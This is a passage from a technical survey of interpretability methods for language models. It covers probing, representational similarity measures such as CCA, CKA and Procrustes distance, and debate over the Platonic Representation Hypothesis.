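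For the rest, the reply is to measure something other than the amount of information. An encrypted letter contains as much information as the original, and nobody without the key can use it. Description length reflects this difference, because a probe would need a great many examples to learn from the encrypted version. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, make the argument explicit. They hold that probing should measure how much a representation helps a learner with a given task, and they treat the representation and the probe together as one model. Its score is the Bayesian evidence,

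$$p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{h}, P) = \int p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{h}, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid P)\, d\theta,$$

where $P$ specifies the kind of probe and $\theta$ its weights. This is the probability of all the labels, averaged over every setting of the weights in proportion to how plausible that setting was before training. If the probe is too simple, no setting fits the labels well. If it is too flexible, some settings fit, but so many others don't that the average is low. Written as a product of predictions, each based on the labels before it, the evidence is also the probability behind an online code, so the two measures are closely related.

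Immer and colleagues add the step of choosing, for each representation, the probe that gives it the highest evidence. Across 28 tasks, random representations never scored above pretrained ones. A linear probe was sufficient for random representations, but BERT's sometimes did better with a nonlinear one. On some tasks about word forms, BERT scored below fastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence.

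Researchers still disagree about linear probes. Immer and colleagues reject the common assumption that information is easy to extract if a linear probe can read it and hard otherwise. For example, if the plural subjects form a ring around the singular ones in activation space, a small nonlinear probe finds the boundary from a few examples, but a linear probe never does. The argument for linear probes is that a network's layers also begin with weighted sums of activations, so the next layer could plausibly read a linear direction. The right probe depends on whether one wants to know how useful the representation is to a new learner or how accessible it is to the model that produced it.

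### Information that a model does not use

Even if everyone agreed on the right probe, it would show only that a property is present, not that the model uses it. For example, a model can encode the subject's number in its last layer and still choose the verb form based on the nearest noun. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and observing how the predictions change.

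They begin with a linear probe for the property. With two labels, the probe relies on a single direction $w$ of length 1, and they erase that direction from every representation:

$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w.$$

For instance, if $w = (1, 0)$, the representation $(3, 2)$ becomes $(0, 2)$. The property may also be readable from other directions, so they train a new probe on the altered representations, erase its direction, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always choosing the most common label. They then pass the altered representations through the rest of the model. Erasing any direction can make the model's predictions worse, so they compare the result with the effect of erasing the same number of random directions.

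In BERT, a probe's accuracy at reading a property was a poor guide to how much the model's word predictions depended on that property. Removing part-of-speech information seriously harmed the predictions, but removing information about where phrases begin and end barely harmed them, even though a probe could read that information well above chance. Two models with equal probing scores could therefore differ greatly in how they use the property.

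Removal eliminates what linear probes can find, but later layers might still recover the property nonlinearly. It can also remove too much. Plural subjects tend to occur with certain determiners and topics, so a direction that predicts number may also carry some of that information, and removing random directions doesn't control for this. A drop in accuracy is therefore evidence that the model used something in the removed directions, but not necessarily the property the probe was trained to predict. Interchange interventions, which replace an activation with one from another input, test such claims more precisely.

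### The classical pipeline, layer by layer

The most influential layer-by-layer result comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which found that the layers of BERT that matter for different language tasks come in the same order as the stages of older language software. Before neural networks, this software usually tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally linked expressions that refer to the same person, such as "the doctor" and "she" (coreference).

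One of their measures is the expected layer. They train a series of probes, where the probe for layer $\ell$ may use all layers up to $\ell$, and record by how much each additional layer improves the score. If $\Delta_\ell$ is that improvement,

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell}.$$

If the scores after layers 0 to 3 are 70, 85, 90 and 90, the improvements are 15, 5 and 0, and the expected layer is $(1 \cdot 15 + 2 \cdot 5)/20 = 1.25$. The expected layer is an average over many sentences. On individual sentences BERT could depart from the order, for example by revising the tag of an ambiguous word after later layers had resolved the meaning.

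Nearly all the early evidence came from BERT and models of its generation. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. An October 2025 version, titled *Echoes of BERT*, reported that newer models keep the order found in BERT, with syntax in early layers, meaning and named entities in the middle, and discourse (relations that extend beyond the sentence) in late ones. *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results*, an informal write-up of tests on Llama models with texts as short as "An apple", found only part of this order and suggests that large models may deviate from it. It tests for facts such as whether the object is edible, so it does not cover the same stages.

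For single words, Li and Subramani used one set of probes to predict the lemma (the dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and another to predict the inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English and five other languages, linear probes predicted the lemma best in the first layers, with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0, and less well in later layers. Accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, but much less in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. The decline was less steep for probes with a hidden layer, so part of it is due to the lemma's encoding changing from linear to nonlinear. Linear probes predicted inflection with an accuracy of 0.9 to 1.0 in every layer, with somewhat lower figures for Turkish.

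The pattern was the same in old and new models, before and after instruction tuning. But all 25 models are Transformers, so the agreement may come from the architecture, the task of predicting words, or language itself.

### GPT-2, ELMo and fixed word vectors

*Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with different designs: GPT-2 XL (a 48-layer Transformer), ELMo, and GloVe, which, like fastText, assigns each word a fixed vector. A linear probe classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical from the models' activations. The sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of pairs such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 tasks.

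GPT-2 XL scored best in every broad category. ELMo came close on syntax and fell further behind on morphology (word forms and agreement) and on phenomena that combine syntax with meaning. Surprisingly, GloVe scored above 0.9 on 26 of the 67 tasks and sometimes beat ELMo, even though He and colleagues averaged its word vectors, which discards word order.

Word order can't explain those scores, so the probes must have relied on which words appeared. In the task on quantifiers, for example, "No boy knew fewer than six guys" is grammatical and "No boy knew at most six guys" is not. A probe can learn that "at most" means "ungrammatical" without any representation of grammar. This is the same problem as with the control tasks, here in a benchmark designed for comparing probabilities rather than training classifiers. He and colleagues dropped the 26 tasks from their analysis of GPT-2's layers.

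On the remaining 41 tasks, they recorded the first layer at which a probe reached 99% of its best score. This was around layer 14 for syntax, 16 for morphology and 20 for phenomena that involve meaning. Tasks with more complex sentences also tended to need more layers, with a correlation of 0.58.

This study and Li and Subramani's use "morphology" for different things, so finding morphology after syntax only seems to contradict their result and the classical pipeline. Li and Subramani could read inflection from the first layer on, and the word "disgusts" itself shows that it is a singular form. Judging whether it agrees with "casseroles" requires finding the subject, so a model needs some syntax first.

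The study is weaker evidence about architectures, and ELMo's lower scores may not show much about what recurrent networks can represent. GPT-2 XL's score is the best from 48 layers, while ELMo's is the best from two. He and colleagues used the vector at the last word for both models, but half of ELMo's vector comes from a network that reads from right to left and has seen almost none of the sentence at that point. The models also differ in size and training data.

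### Comparing models of different width and depth

Comparisons between models usually express depth as a percentage, because layer 12 is the last layer of a small BERT but only a quarter of the way through GPT-2 XL. Skean and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, plot Pythia, Mamba and BERT on this scale and find that intermediate layers often give more useful representations than the final one. Comparing only final layers can therefore mislead. If researchers compare each model's best layer, they need to choose it using different data from the data they use for the reported scores, because the maximum of 48 noisy scores tends to be higher than the maximum of two.

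A linear probe has more weights when a model's vectors are wider, which gives it more capacity to memorise. *Where meaning lives* (2026) compares models whose vectors range from 1,024 numbers in BERT Large to 5,376 in Gemma 3 27B. A linear probe for 45 tags has about 46,000 weights on the first and 242,000 on the second. Researchers can expose the effect of this difference by reporting selectivity or description length, or address it by restricting every probe to the same number of dimensions.

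Torroba Hennigen and colleagues searched for the dimensions that carry the most information about a property such as tense. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions one at a time would mean training about 38,400 neural probes, so they instead fitted a Gaussian distribution to the vectors for each value of a property, because dimensions can be dropped from a Gaussian without refitting it. Over 36 languages, 35 dimensions were enough on average to recover a reasonable share of the information, and two dimensions largely separated past from present tense in English. FastText nearly always needed fewer dimensions than BERT, a difference that a score for the whole vector would not show.

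Researchers also have to give the models the same words and extract the vectors in the same way. Tokenisers split words differently, and Li and Subramani use the last piece of each word to represent the whole word. BERT's vector for "keys" can reflect the words that follow, whereas GPT-2's can't. *Where meaning lives* raises the question of whether the layer where a property seems to be located depends on how researchers extract the vectors.

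Each model then needs its own untrained copy as a baseline, with the same architecture, width and tokeniser, and models are compared by their improvement over these copies. Hewitt and Liang's untrained LSTM shows how much the baseline matters, since it reached 96.3% without having learned anything from context. Because it used ELMo's trained word vectors, it is a suitable baseline for what the LSTM layers learned but not for what the whole model learned.

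Some of these precautions are now routine. *Holmes* (Waldis and colleagues), a benchmark that draws on a review of over 270 probing studies, uses linear probes on frozen models and checks them with both control tasks and description length. Researchers' choice of what to study has changed less. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on what Transformers know about syntax and found that they focus too much on English, BERT, and easy phenomena such as parts of speech and agreement. Seeds also remain a problem, since a difference in probing scores between one GPT-2 and one ELMo could come partly from the particular runs.

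## Measuring how similar two models' representations are

Researchers can compare two models' representations by running both models on the same inputs, recording the activations at one layer of each, and computing a single number for how similar the two sets of activations are. These similarity measures need no labels, unlike a probe, which tests for one property at a time and requires someone to choose that property and label sentences for it. Dozens of similarity measures exist, and they can give conflicting results for the same pair of models because each leaves out different aspects of the activations.

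### Why units cannot be matched by number

Let $R$ be a matrix of one model's activations, with a row for each of $N$ inputs and a column for each unit, and let $R'$ be the corresponding matrix for the other model. Comparing the matrices column by column isn't meaningful. Reordering a network's hidden units leaves its function unchanged, so we have no reason to expect models trained from different seeds to have similar units in the same positions. If the models have different widths, the matrices also have different numbers of columns.

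Searching for the best reordering of the units doesn't solve the problem, since a property can be spread over several units. Suppose a model with two units represents the inputs a, b, c and d as $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and a second model uses the same four points rotated by 45 degrees. The distances between the points are the same in both models, but the correlation between any unit of one model and any unit of the other is only 0.71 or −0.71, so no pairing of units shows that the representations match.

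Klabunde and colleagues classify measures by their invariances, the transformations of the activations that leave the score unchanged. Most measures ignore reordering and rotation, and they differ mainly in whether they also ignore stretching some directions more than others. Ignoring rotation is also a choice, because if the axes of a representation have meanings of their own, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", the axes of a rotated copy no longer have those meanings.

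The formulas below assume that each column of $R$ and $R'$ has a mean of zero, so researchers first subtract each column's mean from its entries. Adding the same vector to every activation then doesn't change any of the scores.

### Canonical correlations

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes a weighted sum of the units in each model and chooses the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on:

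$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\, w'_i} \mathrm{corr}(R w_i,\; R' w'_i), \qquad m_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \rho_i,$$

where $D$ is the width of the narrower model. Take a copy of the four points with the second axis stretched threefold, so that c and d move to $(0,3)$ and $(0,-3)$. Both canonical correlations are still 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. In general, CCA ignores every invertible linear map. One argument in its favour is that the next layer could undo any such map, so the network's behaviour need not change. The price is that a direction with a millionth of the variance counts as much as the strongest one.

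Singular value CCA (SVCCA) tries to remove noise before applying CCA. It keeps only the principal components (the directions of greatest variance) that together explain a set share of the variance, usually 99%. The threefold stretch leaves the shorter axis with 10% of the variance, so SVCCA keeps both axes and the score stays at 1. A tenfold stretch would leave the shorter axis with just under 1%, so SVCCA would discard it. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but gives more weight to those that account for more of the first model's activations.

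CCA also needs many inputs. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out that no measure with this invariance is meaningful when a representation has more dimensions than there are inputs. Suppose two unrelated models, each with 768 units, process 500 sentences. The 500 vectors in each model will almost certainly be linearly independent, so some linear map transforms one set exactly into the other, and every canonical correlation is 1.

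### Comparing the pattern among inputs

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching units altogether. For each model, one computes the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives an $N \times N$ table. Linear CKA treats the two tables as long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It is equal to

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R') = \frac{\lVert R^\top R' \rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^\top R \rVert_F \,\lVert R'^\top R' \rVert_F},$$

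where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In the example, the original table has eight nonzero entries, each 1 or −1. A rotation leaves the table as it is, so CKA is 1. In the stretched copy, the four entries for a and b are still 1 or −1, while those for c and d are 9 or −9. The cosine is $40/\sqrt{8 \cdot 328}$, or about 0.78.

Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, write CCA and CKA in a form that makes the difference clear. Let $u_i$ be the principal components of one model, each a pattern of values over the inputs with length 1, and let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along each, up to a constant. Let $w_a$ and $\mu_a$ be the same for the other model. Then

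$$\mathrm{CCA} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i,a} \langle u_i, w_a\rangle^2, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \sum_{i,a} \frac{\lambda_i\, \mu_a}{\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}\sqrt{\sum_b \mu_b^2}}\, \langle u_i, w_a\rangle^2,$$

where this version of CCA averages the squared correlations. CCA gives every component the same weight, whereas CKA weights each overlap by the product of the two variances. A shared component with a tenth of the variance of another therefore contributes only a hundredth as much to CKA.

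Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each model and correlates the two lists. With ordinary distances, the stretched copy scores only 0.32. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that RSA with suitable centring is equivalent to linear CKA. Even a preprocessing step can therefore change the score a great deal, so the low score doesn't mean that RSA has found a difference that CKA missed.

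The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one representation until it lies as close as possible to the other and measures what is left over:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert RQ - R' \rVert_F^2 = \lVert R \rVert_F^2 + \lVert R' \rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert R^\top R' \rVert_*.$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. If we first scale both matrices so that $\lVert R \rVert_F = \lVert R' \rVert_F = 1$, the distance ranges from 0 to 2, and the distance for the stretched copy is about 0.21.

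Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure. If $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in one model, and $\mathcal{N}'_k(i)$ the set in the other, the score is the average share of neighbours they have in common:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k(i) \cap \mathcal{N}'_k(i)|}{k}.$$

A similar measure, Jaccard similarity, divides by the size of the union of the two sets instead of $k$. With $k = 2$, the neighbours of a in the original are c and d. Stretching moves both of them away, so b becomes the closest input to a and replaces one of them as a neighbour. The same happens to b, while c and d keep their neighbours, so the score when dividing by $k$ is 0.75. The distances between far-apart inputs do not affect this measure.

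### Stitching two models together

Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's representation. Researchers take the layers of model A up to layer $\ell$ and the layers of model B after layer $m$, and train a small map $S$ between them:

$$\hat{y} = f^{B}_{>m}\big(S(f^{A}_{\le \ell}(x))\big).$$

This training changes only $S$. If the combined model predicts nearly as well as B did, then A's activations contain the information B's upper layers use, in a form that $S$ can translate. If $S$ is linear, it can undo a stretch, so the stretched copy would score perfectly. The linear maps that Armstrong and colleagues used to transfer probes from one model to another work on the same principle.

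As with probes, a flexible $S$ may itself compute some of what B needs, rather than find it in A's representation. Stitching A to B also doesn't measure information in A that B doesn't use, so stitching B to A can give a different result. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, mention an argument that stitching captures aspects of a representation that CKA can't, but they consider it much more compute-intensive because every pair of models needs a newly trained connecting layer.

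| Measure | Changes it ignores, besides rotation | Score for the stretched copy |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1 |
| SVCCA | Uniform scaling; directions with very little variance | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Uniform scaling | 0.78 |
| RSA, ordinary distances | Uniform scaling | 0.32 |
| Procrustes distance, normalised | Uniform scaling | 0.21 (0 means identical) |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k = 2$ | Uniform scaling; any change that keeps the same neighbours | 0.75 |
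| Stitching with a linear map | Any invertible linear map | No loss of accuracy |

### An LSTM compared with itself and with taggers

In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) made early use of such a measure to follow a language model through training. They trained a two-layer LSTM on over 227 million tokens of Wikipedia. To find out what counts as a high score, they compared the model after each pass through the data with the final state of a second LSTM that had a different initialisation. The SVCCA score rose during training but levelled off near 0.64, well below the theoretical maximum of 1, even though the two models had the same design and training data.

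They then trained separate LSTMs to predict a label for the next word, such as its part of speech or its topic (the Wikipedia article it came from), and compared the language model's layers with those of the taggers. The language model's LSTM layers were most similar to those of the simple part-of-speech tagger and least similar to those of the topic tagger. Similarity to the topic tagger also took longest to settle. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the model learns parts of speech early and keeps learning about the topic later.

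However, a tagger's representation contains more than its labels. Taggers trained on shuffled labels also scored above zero, probably because the structure of the text shapes the representation whatever the task. For most of training, the language model was less similar to the real topic tagger than to one trained on shuffled topics. The word vectors changed in the opposite way from the later layers. Saphra's (2021) thesis, *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models*, reports that word vectors learned for different tasks are very similar at first and gradually become specific to each task.

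The accuracy of probes on the same LSTM stayed almost constant throughout training, although the model improved considerably. Saphra and Lopez take this as evidence that probes are unsuited to studying how a model learns. It's also possible that the labels were readable from the start, as they were in Hewitt and Liang's untrained LSTM, and that the model improved in other respects.

### Testing the measures on BERT

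Researchers have no agreed true similarity to check a measure against. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) instead require that a measure respond little to changes that barely affect what a network can do, and clearly to changes that do affect it.

For the first requirement, they compared BERT models that differed only in their pretraining seed. PWCCA rated layer 7 of one model as further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, rating layer 7 as closer to its counterpart than to layer 4 or layer 10 of its own model. Using SVCCA, Saphra and Lopez found the reverse of the PWCCA result, with a layer more similar to its counterpart in another LSTM than to the other layer of its own. The difference in measure may explain the conflict, but so may the Transformer's design. Each layer adds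 its output to that of the layer before, which may keep the layers of one network alike in the weak directions to which CCA gives full weight.

For the second requirement, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews from what remained. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original exceeded the typical distance between two seeds. PWCCA reached this point after about 55% of the components were gone, when the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 75%. Procrustes distance reached it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%. CKA reached it only at 97%, when accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The weighting by variance explains this, since the last few per cent of components to be deleted contain most of the variance.

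Ding and colleagues then ranked many representations by their distance from the best-performing one and checked whether this order matched the loss of accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 would be a perfect match:

| What varied between the models | Accuracy to predict | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
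| Fine-tuning seed | HANS, misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The third row uses the 100 BERT models from McCoy and colleagues. All 100 score about the same on ordinary MNLI sentences, yet their activations on those sentences gave some indication of how each model would do on HANS. So PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed, which looked like a defect in the first test, partly reflects real differences in what the models learned. But no measure predicted accuracy well on the other two tests, shown in the last two rows.

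*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison, testing 24 measures on language, image and graph networks. Its language models were BERT, its variant ALBERT, and SmolLM2, a newer model with 1.7 billion parameters. Two of the six tests checked whether similarity follows differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four checked whether a measure can distinguish between models trained on true and random labels, models trained with and without a shortcut in the data, models trained on altered and unaltered text, and layers at different depths.

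Averaged over the tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. On BERT models trained to classify film reviews, its correlation was 0.96 with the distance between layers, 0.48 with differences in the predicted probabilities, and close to zero (−0.06) with differences in accuracy. On the shortcut test, where 1 means that the measure separates the groups perfectly, CKA scored 0.38. The best measures, all based on nearest neighbours, reached only 0.64, while many measures scored 1.00 in the image example. This seriously limits the use of similarity scores for telling whether two language models follow different rules.

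Preprocessing also affected the results. ReSi includes two versions of the Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale the activations to the same overall size. The version with scaling scored 0.49 at telling true labels from random ones in BERT, and the version without it scored 0.86, so much of the difference between true and random labels seems to have been in the size of the activations. All the tests except the one on layers at different depths compared only last layers, so their results may not hold for earlier layers.

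These rankings differ somewhat from the results of Ding and colleagues, who found Procrustes distance the most consistent. Klabunde and colleagues rank it in the upper half and recommend CKA or the related distance correlation for language models. The choice of measure depends on the kind of difference one is looking for. Wu and colleagues found that RSA and linear CKA separated 35 image models by architecture and training method better than more flexible linear mappings, which are less able to tell models apart because they can undo more of the differences between them.

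### Outliers and missing neurons

A single unusual input can dominate CKA. If we add a fifth input to the original four, at $(0,0)$ in one model and $(10,0)$ in the other, CKA falls from 1 to 0.03, even though the first four inputs haven't moved and the boundary between c and d still separates them. Davari and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, explain this sensitivity mathematically and show that CKA is also sensitive to transformations that leave classes just as easy to separate with a linear boundary. They also changed the CKA value by deliberately altering representations, while the models' behaviour stayed nearly the same.

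Recording too few neurons causes a different error. Neuroscientists who compare a language or image model with a brain can record only a small sample of the brain's neurons, and Kang and colleagues prove that this makes CCA and CKA too low on average. The principal components of a small sample mix the components of the whole population, so they overlap less with the components of the other system. In the four-point example, keeping only the first unit of one copy lowers its CKA with the complete original from 1 to 0.71.

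The strength of the effect depends on the number of inputs per recorded neuron, and the weakest components are affected first. To correct for it, Kang and colleagues assume that the variances of the full population fall off according to a power law, estimate the rate of decline from the sample, and calculate how much overlap the sampling has destroyed. This method can recover only the strongest components. Researchers can record every unit of an open-weight language model, so the problem arises there only if they use a subset to save memory. The bias makes representations look less similar than they are, whereas CCA with too few inputs makes everything look alike. Both biases are reasons to compare a score with its null baseline, the score for unrelated representations.

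### Similarity scores and behaviour

The stretched copy is a small case of the result by Braun and colleagues that equal function permits different representations, since the next layer can undo the stretch. In wider networks CKA can fall much further than 0.78. If one stretches a single unit by a factor of $s$ in a layer of $D$ uncorrelated units with equal variance, the CKA between the old and new activations is

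$$\frac{s^2 + D - 1}{\sqrt{D}\,\sqrt{s^4 + D - 1}},$$

which approaches $1/\sqrt{D}$ as $s$ grows. For 768 units that is about 0.04, for two networks with identical outputs. A Transformer normalises its activations between layers, which removes some of this freedom, but a low CKA still doesn't show that two models behave differently.

No rescaling explains the difference between the two picture-drawing networks in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, since one represents a symmetry once and the other represents it in two separate parts. The deletion test shows the opposite failure. After losing most of its components, BERT's last layer was still about as similar to the original, by CKA, as the last layer of a BERT trained from another seed, even though a probe performed much worse on it.

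Similarity can nevertheless be related to behaviour in practice. Potter and colleagues had 23 open-weight models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, play games in all 276 pairs, including each model with a copy of itself. They measured each pair's similarity using linear CKA on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, averaged over every combination of layers.

In one game, one model gave a one-word hint and the other guessed the secret word. The most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar pairs. More similar pairs also earned more in two games about sharing money. But when the two models pooled ideas before writing a story or a haiku, more similar pairs produced fewer distinct texts, with no clear difference in quality.

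The relation remained after the researchers accounted for differences in size and general knowledge, for a shared model family or tokeniser, and for pairs of identical models. It was strongest for CKA between the first third of the models' layers, which may mean that handling words and their meanings in a similar way matters most. But the researchers only observed existing models and didn't change their representations, so something else the models share, such as overlapping training data, could explain both the similarity and the cooperation.

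Potter and colleagues average similarity over all combinations of layers, so even a model compared with itself doesn't score 1. The highest score, 0.92, was for Phi-4 compared with itself. The lowest, 0.106, was for two models from the same family, Gemma 3 with 4 billion and with 12 billion parameters. Outliers of the kind that Davari and colleagues describe could produce such a low score, but Potter and colleagues don't identify the cause. The trends still held for all four variants of CKA that they tried, and for a second score that matches each layer with its most similar counterpart.

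## Whether capable models converge on the same representations

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that very different networks come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve. If so, a finding about one capable model would probably hold for the others too. Later researchers have questioned the similarity scores behind the proposal and whether models with similar representations reason in similar ways.

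### The hypothesis and its first evidence

The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on the same statistical model of reality, even if they are trained on different data, with different objectives, or on images rather than text. It is named after Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence describing it are two shadows of the same scene. If a vision model and a language model both recover that scene, they should represent it as similar to the same other scenes.

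Huh and colleagues tested whether vision and language models converge on the same representations, using 1,024 images with captions. They gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each image, they measured how many of its ten nearest neighbours had captions that were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its own caption. They did this for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. The overlap was higher for language models that predicted text better.

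They suggest several causes of convergence. Every additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that handles many tasks. Larger networks can come closer to the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also describe an idealised learner that bases the distance between two observations on how often they occur together. All such learners would have the same distances, because the distances depend only on those frequencies.

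### Why unrelated representations score above zero

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two artefacts that can make larger models look more alike than smaller ones. One comes from width, because CKA's null baseline (its score for unrelated representations) rises with the number of units.

To see why, fill two matrices $R$ and $R'$, each with $n$ inputs and $d$ units, with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1. Such data are isotropic, meaning that no direction has more variance than any other. Each entry of $R^\top R'$ is a sum of $n$ random products, so its square averages about $n$. There are $d^2$ entries, which gives

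$$\lVert R^\top R' \rVert_F^2 \approx n d^2.$$

For $R^\top R$, the $d$ entries on the diagonal are sums of $n$ squares, so each is about $n$ and its square about $n^2$. The roughly $d^2$ other entries again have squares of about $n$. Therefore

$$\lVert R^\top R \rVert_F^2 \approx d n^2 + d^2 n = nd(n+d),$$

and the same holds for $R'$. Linear CKA divides the first quantity by the product of the two norms, so

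$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{n d^2}{nd(n+d)} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 4,000 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, two matrices of noise have a CKA of about 0.8. With 100,000 inputs, it would be about 0.04. When there are many more dimensions than inputs, nearly all the inputs are at right angles to one another in both models, and CKA counts this as similarity. Extra dimensions also inflate the score of models that are partly similar. Gröger and colleagues prove, for a simple model of such data, that CKA approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows and the number of inputs stays fixed, however weak the true similarity.

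Real activations are not isotropic. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all random pairings of the inputs:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}\cdot\mathrm{PR}'}}{n-1}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along one model's principal components, and $\mathrm{PR}'$ is the same quantity for the other model. PR, the participation ratio, is an effective number of dimensions. If ten components share all the variance equally, it is 10, and with 1,000 inputs the baseline is only about 0.01. A model's width alone therefore doesn't determine the baseline, which also depends on how the activations spread out.

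Neighbour overlap has a much simpler baseline. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's $k$ neighbours in one model has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of also being a neighbour in the other, where $n$ is the number of inputs. The expected fraction of neighbours they share is therefore also $k/(n-1)$, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, regardless of width.

### Searching over layers, and calibration by shuffling

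The other artefact comes from depth. Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare all pairs and report the highest score. The highest of many chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, and deeper models have more pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected excess grows at most in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, so it increases by at most about a quarter between these two cases. Deeper models are usually wider as well, so the two artefacts compound.

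To correct for both, they shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image now goes with another image's caption, and compute the similarity again. This destroys any real correspondence but leaves the width and the spread of the activations as they were. They repeat it at least 200 times and choose a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated representations would exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

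$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

With a threshold of 0.80, a raw CKA of 0.85 becomes 0.25, and anything below the threshold becomes 0. If the reported score is the best over all pairs of layers, they apply the same shuffle to every layer and take the best score for each shuffle, so the threshold accounts for the search. Calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the best would still inflate the score somewhat.

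They then repeated the comparison by Huh and colleagues with 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the capability of the language model:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for chance | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance (one vision family only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
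| Neighbour overlap, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance by both kinds of measure. The increase in similarity with capability weakened only for the measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs. A version of CKA that responds only to very short distances showed no similarity beyond chance in most pairs, so the models shared neighbouring inputs but not the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that capable models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because models that shared all distances would also share neighbours.

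### Larger collections and longer connections

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) challenge even the local version in *Back into Plato's Cave*. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, the neighbour overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on much larger collections of images unless $k$ grows in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share only coarse structure.

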